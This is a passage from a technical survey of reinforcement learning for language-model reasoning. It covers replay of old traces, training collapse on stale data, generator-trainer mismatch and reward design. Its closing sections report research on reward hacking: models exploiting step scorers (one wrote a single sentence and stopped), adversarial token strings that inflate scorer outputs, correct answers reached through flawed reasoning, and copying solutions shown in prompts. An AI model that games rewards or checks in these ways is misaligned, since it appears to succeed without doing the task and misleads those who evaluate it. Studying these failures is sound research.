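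PrefixRL and POPE include the original problems in training to keep the model from depending on help. MInTRL switches the judge off after an early phase and continues with ordinary reinforcement learning. During that phase, Chen and colleagues compared the rewards of corrected and unaided traces. Corrected traces earned clearly higher rewards at first, but the gap narrowed towards zero, so the model was increasingly able to succeed without corrections.

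## Reusing the model's own earlier answers, and training collapse

GRPO usually trains on a trace once, or a few times in quick succession, and then discards it. Using older traces can help the model learn more from correct answers that took a lot of computation to find. It can also speed up training, because a system that generates new traces while it trains on earlier ones keeps more of its chips busy. The drawback is that the model has changed by the time it learns from each trace.

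Old traces are off-policy, and their staleness is the number of updates since the model generated them. Training on traces that are a few updates old usually does little harm. With much older traces, training often goes well at first and then collapses, as reward falls abruptly and severely.

### Replaying correct answers

*DeepSearch*'s store of solutions was a simple form of replay. Zhan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ExGRPO*, choose more carefully what to replay. They store the correct traces for each problem that the model solves only some of the time, and remove the problem once every attempt succeeds. Half the problems in each training batch come from this store:

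1. The system groups stored problems by their latest success rate and picks a group at random, with the most weight on rates near 50%.
2. For a problem in that group, it chooses the stored trace with the lowest average entropy under the current model.
3. It adds this trace to seven new attempts and computes the advantages within the group of eight.

The low-entropy rule is meant to avoid traces that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. When Qwen3-32B rated the reasoning in traces with correct answers, the traces it rated as sound had lower entropy. Replaying a faulty trace many times can teach a model the fault, and some models in these experiments learned to add invalid code to mathematics solutions.

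On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, replay raised average accuracy from 45.3% to 48.3% on six mathematics benchmarks and from 56.4% to 58.3% on three others. Across five models, the average gains on the two sets were 3.5 and 7.6 points, respectively. Those averages include Llama-3.1-8B, on which ordinary training collapsed because the model so rarely succeeded. Replaying its few early successes kept training stable. Batches with 75% replayed problems gave worse results than no replay.

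The method generates only about 6% fewer traces overall, because it samples seven new traces instead of eight on half the problems. Its main benefit is that it keeps rare successes available.

The rule for choosing problems may matter less than Zhan and colleagues suggest. Their weights follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, which is almost flat over success rates between 0 and 1. The group of problems with a 12.5% success rate gets 93% of the weight of the group at 50%. Widening the curve to a standard deviation of 1.5 raised this only to 97%, yet average accuracy in mathematics fell by about 2 points. Such a small change should make almost no difference, so much of the drop is probably noise between runs. The 3-point gain from replay could contain similar noise.

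The earlier method RePO collects traces early in training and revisits them later. It scored an average of 39.2% in Zhan and colleagues' mathematics comparison, lower than ordinary training did. They list it among previously published methods, so differences in training setup may explain part of the gap.

### Generating and training at the same time

Asynchronous training runs generation and updates continuously on separate chips, which avoids waiting for the longest trace in each batch. In *COPC*, Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a model that used tools to solve mathematics problems. Each training step took 411 seconds with synchronous PPO and 237 seconds with an asynchronous version.

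Allowing older traces reduces the waiting further. Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, split four GPUs evenly between generation and training. When traces could be at most 4 updates old, the training GPUs spent 24.2% of their time waiting for data. Raising the limit to 1,024 updates reduced this to 0.6% and shortened the whole run from 22.3 hours to 17.4. Accuracy was about the same, but only because the run with the higher limit used the stabilizing method described below.

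Staleness figures from different papers are not always comparable. Some researchers copy the new weights to the generating program every $S$ updates, so the data are 0 to $S-1$ updates old. Others train on data of a fixed age.

### Why old answers destabilize training

As the model moves away from the version that wrote the data, the importance ratios spread out and a few very large ones dominate the update. The effective sample size measures the loss. For weights $w_i$ it is

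$$\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

A hundred tokens with equal weights have an effective sample size of 100. If one token has a weight of 50 and the other 99 have weights of 0.5, it is about 4, and the update is almost as noisy as one based on four tokens. *Stable Asynchrony*, a 2026 paper by Huang and others, adapts the learning rate to the effective sample size to address this. According to Hu and colleagues, it also uses a baseline that minimizes the variance.

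Wrong answers cause a separate problem. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *BAPO*, found that tokens with negative advantages outnumbered those with positive advantages and contributed more to the update. The model fails more often early in training, and it writes longer traces on hard problems, so failures supply most of the tokens. Training then mostly makes text less likely, including harmless steps in failed traces.

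Ordinary clipping makes this worse because it mainly blocks increases for rare tokens that led to success. If the limit is 1.2 times a token's old probability, a token at 0.01 reaches it at 0.012, but a token at 0.9 never can because its limit would be above 1. The blocked increases would have kept the model's choices varied, so without them entropy falls and the model explores less.

BAPO adjusts both clipping limits at every update until positive tokens supply a set share of the objective. Raising the upper limit includes more rare tokens from successful traces, while raising the lower limit excludes more of the tokens in failed traces that have already become less probable. BAPO outperformed both fixed limits and DAPO's higher upper limit at several levels of staleness. Xi and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model scored 87.1% on AIME 2024, but they compare it with models that other organizations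 trained differently, so the score is weak evidence about the effect of the clipping rule.

Tian and colleagues attributed collapse to certain tokens in failed traces. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on data from an older copy of the model, which they replaced only once every 1,024 updates, and loosened the clipping range from 0.8–1.2 to 0–5. Accuracy rose quickly and then collapsed. In the runs that collapsed, these tokens had become much less likely than when the older copy generated them.

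A trigger is a token with a negative advantage and a ratio below 0.0001. Leaving only the triggers out of the update did not prevent collapse, but leaving out the other tokens that came after the first trigger did.

This happens because token-level ratios don't correct for the text before a token. Suppose training has reduced a token's probability from 0.2 to 0.00001. Its ratio is 0.00005, so it hardly affects the update. If the next token's probability has gone from 0.5 to 0.4, its ratio is 0.8 and it gets most of its normal weight, even though the current model is 20,000 times less likely to reach that point. The updates keep lowering the probability of text in a situation the model almost never encounters. Because the model uses the same parameters for all text, this probably also damages the text it does write.

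Tian and colleagues' method, Mu-GRPO, keeps the loose clipping range but drops a failed trace entirely once it contains a trigger.

### Learning from data hundreds of updates old

OAPL learned from data more than 400 updates old by avoiding importance weights. *Prosperity before Collapse* (Zheng, Zhao and Chen, 2025) kept the weights and changed the clipping. The first experiments trained on traces that were always at least 256 updates old. With ordinary clipping, GRPO remained stable but levelled off at a lower accuracy than with fresh data. Without clipping, it learned much faster and sometimes matched training on fresh data before it collapsed. The old traces were therefore still informative, but clipping discarded much of that information. It tended to remove high-entropy tokens, which often mark the points where the reasoning could go several ways.

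Their method, M2PO, judges the whole batch instead of each token separately. It computes the average squared logarithm of the importance ratios,

$$\hat M_2=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\log w_i)^2,$$

and removes the tokens with the largest values one at a time until the average for the rest is at most 0.04. The calculation includes only tokens that PPO clipping could affect, meaning those whose probability has already moved in the direction of their advantage. Squaring prevents cancellation. The logarithms of ratios of 2 and 0.5 average to zero, but their squares average 0.48.

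If every ratio in a batch were 1.22, M2PO would keep every token, while ordinary clipping would remove those with a positive advantage. If instead 990 tokens had ratios of 1.1 and ten had ratios of 20, the average squared log-ratio would be 0.10, and M2PO would remove seven of the ten outliers to bring it below 0.04. The other three would keep their large weights, so M2PO controls the overall spread of the ratios rather than the influence of any single token.

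The table shows average accuracy in percent on eight mathematics benchmarks. "Fresh" data were at most three updates old.

| Model | GRPO, fresh data | GRPO, 256 updates old | M2PO, 256 updates old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Base-1.7B | 33.0 | 30.4 | 36.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25.2 | 22.5 | 25.3 |
| Qwen3-Base-4B | 50.7 | 40.1 | 51.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.3 | 45.7 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-Base-8B | 53.6 | 46.7 | 55.1 |
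| Qwen2.5-32B | 51.6 | 47.0 | 52.6 |

M2PO on old data matched or beat GRPO on fresh data for five of the six models and scored 0.5 points lower on the sixth. On Qwen2.5-32B, it reduced the share of clipped tokens from 1.22% to 0.06%, close to GRPO's 0.05% on fresh data. On the 1.7B model, M2PO clipped fewer tokens than even GRPO on fresh data, so its higher score may come from looser clipping rather than from the old data.

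Tian and colleagues reran M2PO in their own setup, with data up to 1,023 updates old. Plain GRPO scored 4.0 to 9.1 points lower with this data than with nearly fresh data. M2PO came within 1.4 points of the nearly fresh result on four models and beat it by 1.7 on the fifth. This supports Zheng and colleagues' main finding, with even older data.

Mu-GRPO matched or beat GRPO trained on nearly fresh data on four of the same five models, but scored 2.1 points lower on Qwen3-Base-8B. Its main advantage is speed, as it finished 1.5 times as fast on average. It generated all the data for a run in four large stages, while the standard method switched between generation and training 1,024 times. Using old data does not always save time, however, and M2PO took longer than standard training on two of the five models.

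Some fresh data still help. With the same number of updates and traces, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 48.0% when the traces were generated in four stages and 45.7% when they were all generated at the start.

### Correcting the credit as well as the weight

These methods control how much each token counts, but a token's advantage can also be out of date because it reflects how often the older model went on to succeed.

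Hu and colleagues' method, COPC, uses a learned value model that predicts the chance of success at each point in a trace. The change in this prediction when token $j$ is added, $\delta_j$, estimates how much the token helped. In their experiments the ordinary advantage of a token is the sum of its own change and all later ones. COPC multiplies each later change by that token's importance ratio, clipped to a fixed range and written $\bar w_j$:

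$$\hat A_t=\delta_t+\sum_{j>t}\bar w_j\,\delta_j.$$

Later choices that the current model makes less often therefore count for less. COPC also drops tokens from the update if their own ratios fall outside a set range.

Adding the advantage correction to this token filter raised average accuracy from 48.1% to 50.3% on mathematics with tools and from 40.8% to 44.6% on questions that required searching. It also prevented a sharp decline late in training on the search task. Results on AIME 2025 were similar whether the staleness was 8 or 64 updates.

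The two corrections have to be tuned together, because a strict token filter worked better with a weaker advantage correction and a loose filter worked better with a stronger one. COPC also needs a value model, while GRPO does not.

### Learning rate, staleness and time to collapse

A lower learning rate also limits how far the model moves from the one that generated the data. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how learning rate interacts with staleness in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*. They trained Llama models of 1 and 3 billion parameters on mathematics with plain GRPO, using three intervals between weight copies and four constant learning rates. The table gives the number of updates before collapse, which was the same for both models.

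| Updates between weight copies | Rate $10^{-6}$ | Rate $5\times10^{-7}$ | Rate $2\times10^{-7}$ | Rate $10^{-7}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 64 | Stable | Stable |
| 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | Stable |
| 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

Song and colleagues draw two scaling laws from these results. Whether a run collapses depends roughly on the interval $S$ times the learning rate $\eta$, so doubling the interval halves the largest stable rate. The time a run takes to collapse is inversely proportional to the learning rate and doesn't depend on the interval. In every run that collapsed, the number of updates before collapse times the learning rate was $3.2\times10^{-5}$.

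Halving the learning rate may therefore only delay the collapse. At an interval of 32, reducing the rate from $2\times10^{-7}$ to $10^{-7}$ moved the collapse from update 160 to update 320. The second run would have looked stable if it had been stopped at update 300. At a slightly lower rate of $8\times10^{-8}$, the 3B model trained for about 1,400 updates without collapsing.

Song and colleagues' explanation starts from the distance between the current model and the earlier copy that wrote the data. This distance grows with the learning rate and the number of updates since the copy was made. If old data push the model further in the direction it has already moved, the drift reinforces itself above some threshold. Because the optimizer normalizes the size of its steps, a steady drift covers about the same distance per unit of learning rate. The model therefore leaves the region where its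 updates are reliable once the learning rate, summed over updates, reaches a fixed total. Song and colleagues prove a limit on the bias from old data, but they assume that the drift reinforces itself and keeps its direction between copies.

The laws are less exact than the table suggests. The researchers could record a collapse only when they copied the weights, so at an interval of 32 and the highest learning rate, it could have happened at any time in the first 32 updates. The learning rates they tested are also far apart. The largest stable rate is between $2\times10^{-7}$ and $5\times10^{-7}$ at an interval of 8, and between $8\times10^{-8}$ and $10^{-7}$ at an interval of 32, so it could fall in proportion to anything from about $S^{-0.5}$ to $S^{-1.3}$. Most settings had a single run, although two more runs of the 3B model at an interval of 32 gave the same collapse times.

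The constants also vary between setups, so each new setup needs its own test runs. Qwen3-8B, which Song and colleagues tested only at an interval of 16, collapsed after twice the total learning rate of the Llama models. *Probe the Harness* (Pan, 2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on old data without correction, at a learning rate of $2\times10^{-6}$. With an interval of 96, the model's accuracy fell after about 80 updates, at five times the total learning rate at which the Llama models collapsed. With an interval of 64, it lasted all 100 updates, even though $S\eta$ was 40 times the value at which the Llama models collapsed.

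Monitoring gives little warning of collapse. The similarity between successive gradients rose shortly before collapse, but near the stability boundary it first fell to the same level as in stable runs, so a long period of low similarity did not prove that a run would remain stable.

### Same weights, different probabilities

The mismatch between the generating and training programs can make training collapse even on fresh data. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* gives an example using the weights of Qwen3-8B. After the words "The problem states", the most probable continuation was "that" in the generating program, but a colon and a line break in the training program.

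To isolate the effect, the researchers built a generating program, VeXact, whose probabilities match the training program's exactly. It uses the same implementation of the model as the training program and always adds numbers in the same order, which makes it slower. They then ran the simplest policy gradient, with one update per fresh batch, on the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B. With vLLM, a standard generating program, training reward began to fall after step 280, dropping from 0.574 to 0.255, while with VeXact it rose to 0.753. Only the generating program differed, so the mismatch alone was enough to make training collapse.

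GRPO on a 1.7B model also failed with vLLM. Using the generating program's probabilities in the importance ratio prevented complete collapse, but reward still fell from about 0.9 to 0.4. Even with a correct ratio, an update may not have the intended effect in the generating program. In a test on grade-school problems, 17.3% of token probabilities moved opposite to the sign of their advantage after an update, compared with none when using VeXact.

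Standard monitoring did not detect the early stages of this failure either. When the training program recomputed the old probabilities, the usual KL estimates stayed close to those from the healthy run for 700 steps while reward was already falling.

### Comparing the remedies

Matching the software exactly removes the cause. The alternatives are to store numbers more precisely, apply a correction weight to each token, or leave out tokens or traces on which the two programs disagree. Yu and colleagues compared these on three mixture-of-experts models trained on grade-school mathematics. The table gives average accuracy in percent on five mathematics benchmarks over three runs.

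| Treatment of the mismatch | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 31.0 | 35.8 | 68.3 |
| More precise number format (FP16) | 31.0 | 36.1 | 68.5 |
| Exact correction weight | 32.5 | 35.5 | 68.7 |
| Weight with a fixed cap | 31.4 | 36.0 | 69.1 |
| Weight with a cap that tightens for likely tokens | 34.8 | 37.2 | 69.9 |
| Dropping tokens outside a fixed range (IcePop) | 34.2 | 36.7 | 69.0 |
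| Dropping whole traces | 31.2 | 36.1 | 68.7 |

The tightening cap is Yu and colleagues' own method. Its lead over IcePop was less than a point each time, and the standard deviations in the table range from 0.2 to 2.5 points, so the order of the best two is uncertain. Other studies cited in *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch* found that FP16 improved stability, but it made little difference here, probably because greater precision reduces rounding errors but does not make the two programs choose the same experts. Mismatched expert choices were a major source of the largest differences that Yu and colleagues measured.

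A poor correction can be much worse than none. Qwen1.5-MoE had an average score of 28.9% before training, and training with a fixed cap of 1.13 reduced it to 8.9%. The fixed cap affected about the same share of tokens as the tightening cap, but mostly unlikely ones. Putting a lower limit on small weights reduced the score to 6.0%. Small weights add almost nothing to the variance, so raising them adds error without making the update less noisy.

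*Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch* reached a different conclusion about dropping whole traces. On its 1.7B model, the best substitute for matched software was to combine a fixed cap with dropping traces in which the mismatch had built up. Yu and colleagues tested the two measures separately and on different models, so the results don't directly conflict. The combination still discards some usable data, and it was judged against VeXact, a reference that most training teams lack.

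### What developers of large models do

Large developers use several of these remedies at once. DeepSeek applied the same principle as VeXact at the scale of a leading open model, DeepSeek-V4. It wrote low-level routines that perform arithmetic in the same order whatever the batch size, and optimized them to limit the loss of speed.

The Ling Team, which trains models with about a trillion parameters, uses masks. It described IcePop in a 2025 report on a reasoning model of that size. Its later method, KPop, drops a token when the KL divergence between the two programs' probabilities is too large, so the rule depends on how likely the token is, as Yu and colleagues' cap does.

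According to its report on V3.2, DeepSeek masked a whole trace only if it had a negative advantage and the current model had moved too far from the one that wrote it. This seems sensible because the harmful updates that Tian and colleagues found in their experiments were all in failed traces. DeepSeek also recorded which experts the model used during generation and made the training program use the same ones.

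These reports show that the methods are practical at large scale. They are weaker evidence of how much each method helps, because developers change many things between models and rarely repeat a full training run with one of them removed.

### Why comparisons are hard to trust

Pan set out to test SAN, a method that gives less weight to tokens the current model finds surprising and doesn't need the generator's probabilities. SAN beat the standard methods in two training programs. Pan then checked the code and logs line by line and found four faults in the comparison:

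- **Inactive clipping.** The ratio compared the training program with itself. With one update per batch it was always 1, so clipping never acted in any of the 21 runs with old data, and the "clipped" baseline had no correction at all.
- **The wrong random seeds.** A script overwrote the setting for one baseline, so its three runs all used the same order of problems.
- **A repeated batch.** The queue that simulated old data supplied the same first batch for 33 updates in a row. The logged age of the data looked correct.
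- **A mislabelled loss.** Pan's draft described two variants of SAN as changing only one component of the original. The code changed a second component as well, so comparing them couldn't isolate the intended change.

Fixing these largely removed SAN's lead in one program. At an interval of 96, SAN ended at 75–77% accuracy and the uncorrected baseline at 10–28%, but a baseline with properly capped importance weights ended at 76–79%. In the other program, the same kind of baseline collapsed to zero reward on the repeated batch. With a new batch for every update, it reached about 68% accuracy, still below SAN's 75–77%.

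Pan's study covers one small model on grade-school problems, but the faults could occur in any study of this kind. Pan recommends logging the ratio computed against the probabilities that the generating program recorded, and treating a clipping rate of exactly zero on old data as a warning. Researchers should confirm the settings each run actually used, count the distinct batches, and check the loss code against its formula on a fixed input. They should find the range of settings where each baseline is stable, then compare methods seed by seed.

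GRPO collapsed at intervals as short as 8 in Song and colleagues' runs, but with ordinary clipping it only levelled off in Zheng and colleagues' runs on data 256 updates old. A log of the clipping rate might help explain why these larger studies differ. Different learning rates are another possible cause.

Zheng and colleagues and Tian and colleagues reported results from the checkpoint with the best average score on the test benchmarks. This inflates scores in any study, but it is especially misleading in a study of collapse because it reports a run's peak score even if the run later fails. Choosing the checkpoint on separate problems and also reporting the final score would avoid this. Runs should also continue well past the point where Song and colleagues' second law predicts a collapse, since an unstable run can look healthy until then.

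## What to reward, and how rewards are exploited

Stable training improves whatever the reward measures, which may differ from good reasoning. The methods described so far compute scores in three ways: by checking the final answer, by scoring steps with a model trained for that purpose, and by measuring how often continuations sampled from a step succeed.

| Score | What it measures | Main cost | Typical error |
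|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | Whether the final answer is right | A known answer or a set of tests | A lucky guess earns as much as a sound solution |
| Learned step scorer | How correct or promising a step looks to a trained model | Labelled steps and another model to run | Some bad steps that resemble good reasoning score highly |
| Sampled step value | How often a particular model succeeds from that point | Several continuations per step | The estimate is noisy and depends on which model continues |

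Learned step scorers, often called process reward models, don't all predict the same thing. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Skywork's open scorer for mathematics estimates the chance of success after each step, while Qwen's predicts which step is the first wrong one.

Training also needs a rule for combining the step scores, and this rule can create incentives too. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets a step's reward to the logarithm of its estimated probability of being correct. That logarithm is never positive, so an extra step can't raise the total. Two steps at 90% add up to −0.21 and ten steps at 95% add up to −0.51, so the rule favours the shorter solution even though each of its steps is less reliable. Adding the probabilities instead gives 1.8 and 9.5, which favours padding a solution with extra steps.

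### Noise in sampled step values

A few continuations give only a rough estimate of a step's value. Suppose the model succeeds half the time from some step. Four continuations all succeed with probability 1/16 and all fail with probability 1/16, so the step scores 0 or 1 one time in eight, even though its true value is 0.5. In a trace of twenty such steps, there is a 93% chance that at least one wrongly appears to determine the outcome.

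Comparisons between steps are unreliable too. If one step has a true success rate of 50% and another 75%, scoring each with four continuations gives the worse step the higher score 13% of the time and a tie 22% of the time. The standard error for the 50% step is 0.25, and reducing it to 0.05 takes 100 continuations. Even with four continuations per step, scoring all twenty steps takes about as many tokens as 38 complete traces if the steps are equally long.

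More samples reduce the noise but don't change what the value measures. A wrong step can still score well if the model usually corrects the mistake later, and a correct step can score zero if the model can't carry out the next one.

Wei and colleagues describe a growing use of tree search to label steps automatically and train a scorer on the labels. Random errors in the labels partly cancel over thousands of examples, but systematic errors remain. If lucky guesses often follow a certain kind of step, the scorer will learn to rate such steps highly.

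### Why search makes a flawed score more dangerous

A search keeps the highest-scoring of many candidates, so it favors those whose scores overestimate their true value. Suppose it compares ten steps, each with a true value of 0.5, and scores each step by the fraction of its four continuations that succeed. There is a 48% chance that at least one step scores a perfect 1, and the highest score averages 0.86.

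Revisiting a step would correct a random scoring error, but a learned scorer gives the step the same wrong score every time. If the scorer badly overrates 1 in 100 wrong steps, a model that writes one wrong step has a 1% chance of producing an overrated one. A search over 100 wrong steps has a 63% chance of including at least one, and may then choose it over a sound step. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (2025) describes this problem in beam search, which keeps only the highest-scoring partial solutions at each stage.

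In their earlier survey, Wei and colleagues distinguish a score that guides one search from a reward that changes the model's parameters. An error in the search score affects one answer, while an error in the reward makes the overrated text more common in later answers. If the next round of search uses those answers, the flaw becomes more common there too. Reward hacking means raising the score without doing the task better.

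### How models exploit step scorers

Tiwari and colleagues tested Skywork's scorers with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and Qwen's 7-billion-parameter scorer, first by editing existing solutions. Rewording a solution, which shouldn't affect its score, changed the two larger scorers' averages by at most 0.04. Inserting a false assumption lowered the average by 0.78 with Qwen's scorer but by only 0.15 with Skywork's. Attaching the solution to an unrelated question lowered the average by only 0.32 with Qwen's scorer and 0.20 with Skywork's. The paper describes Skywork's scorer as the one that reliably detects this mismatch, but those averages don't support that claim.

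They then used gradients to find 100-token strings that raised the scores of flawed solutions. On eight held-out solutions, such a string raised the small Skywork scorer's average from 0.31 to 0.92. The larger Skywork scorer's average rose only from 0.32 to 0.38, and Qwen's fell slightly.

The last test was ordinary GRPO on AIME 2024 problems, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and a step scorer as the only reward. With the small Skywork scorer, reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 while accuracy never passed 4%. With Qwen's scorer, reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The model had learned to write one sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step, and then stop. Each trace received the score of its lowest-scoring step, so a trace with only this sentence scored well because the sentence contained no errors. Qwen's scorer had completely resisted the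 token attack, so that kind of test is a poor guide to which exploits will emerge during reinforcement learning.

To see what the Skywork scorer had rewarded, Tiwari and colleagues reworded the trained model's answers without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472, compared with 0.246 for the untrained model. They attribute 43% of the gain from training to style. The other 57% remained after rewording, but better reasoning can't explain most of it, because accuracy barely changed.

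The experiment shows how easily a model can exploit a step scorer used alone. It provides less evidence about a scorer combined with an answer check. The problems were also so hard for this model that an outcome reward would have given it little to learn from.

*DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons for training without a step scorer:

- It is hard to say what counts as one step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to judge whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labels are too expensive at scale.
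- A learned scorer leads to reward hacking, and retraining it to keep up takes computation and complicates the system.

DeepSeek found step scorers useful for picking the best of several answers and for guiding a search. Choosing among a few answers gives a model much less opportunity to exploit a flaw in the scorer than thousands of training updates do. DeepSeek judged the scorers' benefit in training too small to justify the extra computation.

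A step reward can also fail without any hacking. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports tests of many step-reward designs on three model sizes and two datasets. The designs split the reasoning into steps at sentences, line breaks or explicit tags, and scored the steps with a language model, with rules that matched intermediate values, or by entropy. None gave a useful learning signal, and the more plausible designs worked differently for algebra and logic.

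One safeguard is to give the step reward only when the final answer passes. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists Posterior-GRPO, which applies this rule to programming and checks answers by running the code. The one-sentence answer above would receive no reward under this rule, but a model could still add impressive but irrelevant steps to a correct solution. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes models trained with step supervision that write convincing steps with no real connection to their final answers.

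### Whether outcome rewards are statistically harder to learn from

An outcome reward says nothing about which step helped, so it seems that learning from it should take far more data. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that under certain conditions it doesn't. They assume that a trace's total reward is the sum of hidden rewards for its $H$ steps. From $n$ traces with known totals, they fit a function that assigns a reward to every step so that the sums match the totals as closely as possible. A learner can then use the fitted rewards as if they were step labels. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the resulting error in the estimated value of a policy $\pi$ is at most a constant times

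$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $\mathcal R$ is the set of reward functions the learner considers, which must include the true one. The coverage coefficient $C$ measures how much more often $\pi$ reaches a given point and takes a given step than the policy that generated the data, as a ratio, at the point and step where that ratio is largest. If $\pi$ reaches some point and takes some step 20% of the time, and the data policy does so 2% of the time, $C$ is at least 10. If the data policy never does something that $\pi$ does, $C$ is infinite and the guarantee is vacuous.

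For a fixed error and coverage, doubling the number of steps requires eight times as many traces. The increase is large but not exponential, and the standard guarantees for step supervision require the same kind of coverage.

The coverage condition is much more demanding for language models than the formula suggests. $C$ can be far smaller than a whole-trace ratio when many traces pass through the same state, as different Lean proofs can. In plain text, the last state and step identify the entire trace, so $C$ is as large as the whole-trace ratio, which can be extremely large. Step supervision has the same problem, so the comparison between the two still holds, but it doesn't show that either can learn from a practical number of traces.

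Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that collects its own data. When one data distribution could cover everything the candidate policies do, the number of traces needed again grows roughly with $H^3$. They also construct a two-step problem where the number of traces needed grows exponentially with the number of features $d$ under outcome rewards, but only as about $d^2$ under step rewards. Even with good coverage, fitting the step rewards first and exploring afterwards can leave the learner stuck, gathering no useful data. Their algorithm avoids this by fitting rewards and values together.

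Step signals may still help in practice because these theorems concern the number of traces needed, not the computation, and assume that the learner can find the best-fitting function. Gradient training on a few noisy traces falls far short of that assumption, and finer credit can reduce the noise, as results from some of the tree methods show. A step scorer can also add information from other problems, which could help when every trace for a problem fails.

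Jia and colleagues also show that rewarding each step by its advantage, meaning how much it improves on a policy's average result from the same point, preserves the original goal whichever policy is used. Rewarding a step by its Q-value, the expected result after the step, may not preserve that goal.

Suppose a model writes a program in two steps and is scored by the fraction of tests the program passes. After opening A, every program passes 70% of the tests. After opening B, the model writes a perfect program 20% of the time and otherwise passes no tests. If each step earns the expected score after it, the best path through A totals 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4 and the best path through B totals 0.2 + 1.0 = 1.2, so training favours the worse program. If each step instead earns the change in expected score, the totals are $0.7-v$ for A and $1.0-v$ for B, where $v$ is the expected score at the start, so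 the perfect program earns more.

The changes in value from step to step always add up to the final result minus the starting value. Errors in the intermediate values cancel as long as the last value comes from the checker and the method credits each step with its own change and all later ones. If the method credits a step only with its own change, an overrated step still earns an undeserved reward.

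### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Outcome rewards are flawed too, because a trace can reach the right answer by guessing, by skipping the hard part or through errors that cancel. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens by sampling solutions to problems from *DAPO*'s dataset with three models of 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. They used Qwen3-32B to look for invalid steps, which it found in 20–40% of the traces with correct answers. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with reinforcement learning, its accuracy rose, but the share of correct-answer traces with invalid steps stayed at about 30%.

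These rates depend on how strict the judge is. Several of the judge models that Ding, Zhang and colleagues tested flagged trivial faults, such as a fraction not in lowest terms. But human review has confirmed the problem. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) identifies six ways in which a 4-billion-parameter model trained on outcomes reached correct answers through flawed reasoning. In one, the model gets past a crucial step in a way that the reviewers could not follow.

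Flawed successes can help early in training. When Ding, Zhang and colleagues treated them as failures, AIME 2024 accuracy rose more slowly at first but ended higher. Their method, FAPO, therefore gives a sound correct trace 1, a flawed correct trace 0 and a wrong trace −1. If a group of eight has one flawed success and seven failures, the mean is −0.875, so the flawed trace has a positive advantage and becomes more likely. If the group instead has five sound traces, one flawed and two wrong, the mean is 0.375 and training makes the flawed trace less likely. The switch happens when sound traces outnumber wrong ones, so it doesn't need a schedule.

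Running Qwen3-32B on every trace would be too slow, so FAPO uses a 4-billion-parameter judge trained on Qwen3-32B's labels. The training also rewards the small judge for locating the error, because it could often guess a yes-or-no label. With this judge, FAPO was more accurate than the baseline at nearly all checkpoints on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and a graduate-level science test. These gains are in final answers, so they can't come merely from exploiting the judge.

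Search, replay and imported traces can all entrench flawed reasoning. If a model solves a problem soundly once in 1,000 attempts and reaches the answer by luck once in 100, about 91% of its successes are flawed. A longer search that checks only final answers will find more sound and flawed solutions in the same proportion. Ding, Zhang and colleagues found that flawed successes were most common on problems with low success rates, where search is most useful.

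A replay store can repeat a flawed trace many times, so *ExGRPO* favours low-entropy traces. Text from a stronger model is also usually checked only for its final answer, so SFT can copy its invalid steps. The 20–40% figure comes from the models' own fresh traces, so the rate in replay stores and teacher datasets could be higher or lower.

### Guidance that gives the answer away

Showing the model a solution during training creates another way to earn the reward without reasoning. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Hide to Guide*, put a stronger model's complete solution in the prompt and ran GRPO as usual. On tests, where no solution was available, the trained model did worse than one trained without help. Liu and colleagues attribute this to reward hacking, because copying the answer from the prompt earns full reward.

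The SMEPO method hides the parts of a solution that the checker tests and leaves the rest visible. It masks every number in mathematics, the code in programming, and the names that lead to the answer in search tasks. The model can follow the plan but has to work out the masked parts itself. The table gives average accuracy in percent for Qwen3-8B-Base, trained with 1,000 problems in each area and traces from a stronger model.

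| Training | Mathematics | Programming | Web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.1 | 51.3 | 20.8 |
| GRPO without solutions | 47.6 | 56.5 | 45.6 |
| GRPO with full solutions | 41.0 | 55.7 | 23.2 |
| GRPO with masked solutions | 50.3 | 59.0 | 48.8 |

Full solutions hurt performance most in web search, where the model could read off the answer instead of learning to search. There, masking helped the model answer only about four more questions correctly, while full solutions made it answer about 28 fewer. In programming, where copying means reproducing a long program, accuracy barely changed, but the model reused much more of the visible code. For a model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's traces, full solutions lowered the mathematics score by only 1.4 points.

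Several variants in mathematics support the explanation that the model was copying. Masking only the final answer gave 43.2%, masking every occurrence of it gave 48.0%, and masking all numbers gave 50.3%. Removing the same amount of text at random gave about 39%, so removing text did not help by itself. Showing the first quarter, half or three-quarters of the solution gave 47.1%, 44.7% and 46.1%, none better than ordinary GRPO. POPE had more success with partial solutions, but it chose the length for each problem and also trained on the problems without showing any of the solution.

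Full solutions may also fail for a reason other than rewarded copying. If all eight traces copy the answer correctly, every advantage is zero and the group contributes no gradient. Liu and colleagues don't separate this effect from the effect of rewarding copying.

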